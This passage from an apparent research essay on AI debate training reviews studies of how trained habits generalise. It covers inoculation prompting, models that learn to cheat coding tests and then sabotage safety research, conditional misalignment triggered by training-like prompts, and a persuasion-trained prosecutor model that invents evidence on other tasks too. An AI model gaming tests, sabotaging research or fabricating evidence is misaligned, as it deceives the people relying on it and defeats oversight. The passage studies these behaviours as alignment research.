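The model had also become more willing to take sides. Asked about fresh and bottled juice, the original weighed both, while the trained version insisted that fresh juice was better. The trained model sometimes argued for the claim and sometimes against it. The figures include only arguments for the claim, so they probably understate the change. The result comes from one small model, one dataset and one training run.

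Each training example consisted of a claim followed by an argument for it, with no text casting the model as a debater. By contrast, when Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, the prompt always assigned them an answer. Research on inoculation prompting suggests that this difference could change what a model learns.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With nothing added to the training prompts, the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the line was removed, but still often in capitals. A similar line that didn't mention the habit had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that a habit the prompt already explains is less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its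 behaviour everywhere. If so, a debate prompt should protect the debater's ordinary behaviour from the effects of training, because it openly asks for one-sided argument.

Wichers and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, when the training signal favoured playful, brief replies. When they asked for brevity in the training prompt, the trained model was playful but hardly any briefer than before. In some cases the prompt produced more of a trait than the training favoured, and training then reduced the trait even when the prompt was absent.

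Research on cheating seems to point the other way. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks, for example by ending a program before the tests could run, also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The models learned to cheat nearly every time, and their misconduct rose in unrelated scenarios, such as one where an AI could frame a colleague. Misconduct did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

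Both lines of work suggest that a habit spreads when the training prompt has not approved it. When Jose and Stastny added a sentence to the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this case, the models cheated just as much but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. In another team's replication, such a sentence had no measurable benefit, so the protection may depend on the model or the tasks. Jose and Stastny also tried giving approval in advance, by training models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses. The models came to speak well of cheating, but when they later learned to cheat, they behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents.

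These findings suggest that the wording of a debate prompt matters even where the reward overrides it. Debaters have permission to argue for their assigned side, so their one-sidedness should largely stay within that role. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, however, the critic Bob's attacks on correct solutions were closer to cheating without permission. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt allowed more of what he learned. The two prompts led to the same critic inside the debate, but they might leave the model with different habits outside it. A debater's habit of inventing evidence could also spread outside the debate if its prompt allows one-sided arguments but not lies.

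Inoculation, which means training with a prompt that approves the behaviour, may only confine it to certain situations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the ones used in training, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller but still present when the model wrote its own training text, as it does in reinforcement learning.

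They found the same pattern in models trained on mixtures of good and bad data. When a fifth of its training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a person bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a person bored on a fishing trip were harmful. A trained debater could likewise seem balanced on everyday questions but become partisan when a user disagrees with it or asks which of two answers is right. Testing it only on everyday questions would miss this.

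### A new side, judge or task

A model that has learned to argue for whichever side the prompt assigns should keep doing so when the sides are swapped, if its training covered both. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on both sides. By contrast, in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model always played the prosecutor, in trials from London's Old Bailey court with a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was almost entirely the change in a model juror's estimated probability of conviction.

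Before training on sceptical jurors, who began with a 10% estimate of guilt, Qwen3-4B as prosecutor raised that estimate by 49 percentage points. After training, it raised it by 86, and it invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. When the researchers then had the trained models sell houses and give nutrition advice, they also invented more claims than before training, and the number more than doubled for Qwen3-8B. The tactic therefore carried over to sides and subjects the models had never trained on. Nobody tested whether they would argue as hard for the defence, which would show how much of their partisanship was tied to seeking convictions.

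In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues collected claims that their models had invented and asked the models whether the case record supported them. Models further along in training accepted more of the same false claims. They made fewer mistakes outside the courtroom role than within it, but training had still weakened their judgment. The weaker judgment could come from general damage caused by the training rather than from loyalty to the prosecution.

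A debater's tactics may not work on a new judge, although debaters' gains largely carried over from one OpenAI judge to another. The judge used in training also affects which tactics a model learns. Qwen3-4B invented evidence in 73% of trials by the end of training with neutral jurors, who began at 50%, and in nearly all trials by the end of training with sceptical ones. A debater trained on a judge who is hard to persuade may keep inventing evidence for a judge who would have accepted the truth.

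A learned tendency to favour one side regardless of the prompt should be less sensitive to the judge, because it doesn't depend on the details of any argument. A critic that has learned to object would keep objecting to a judge who punishes spurious objections, and would lose more often until further training changed this. This tendency seems tied to the critic's role, though, since the same weights defended solutions when playing Alice. Political opinions trained into the weights are more general and affected even agents prompted to take the opposite view.

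Useful effort, such as quoting a hidden text, helps little on a new task with no text to quote, whereas inventing evidence works on any task where nobody checks. A critic trained on mathematics might still object to a sound essay or a correct program, or it might follow its instructions once the problems stop looking like competition mathematics. Developers could find out by giving it correct work from several fields, with a prompt that asks for an honest judgment, and counting how often it agrees. If it objects in mathematics and agrees elsewhere, the training has taught it a habit about one kind of problem, which developers who tested it only on mathematics would mistake for a general one.
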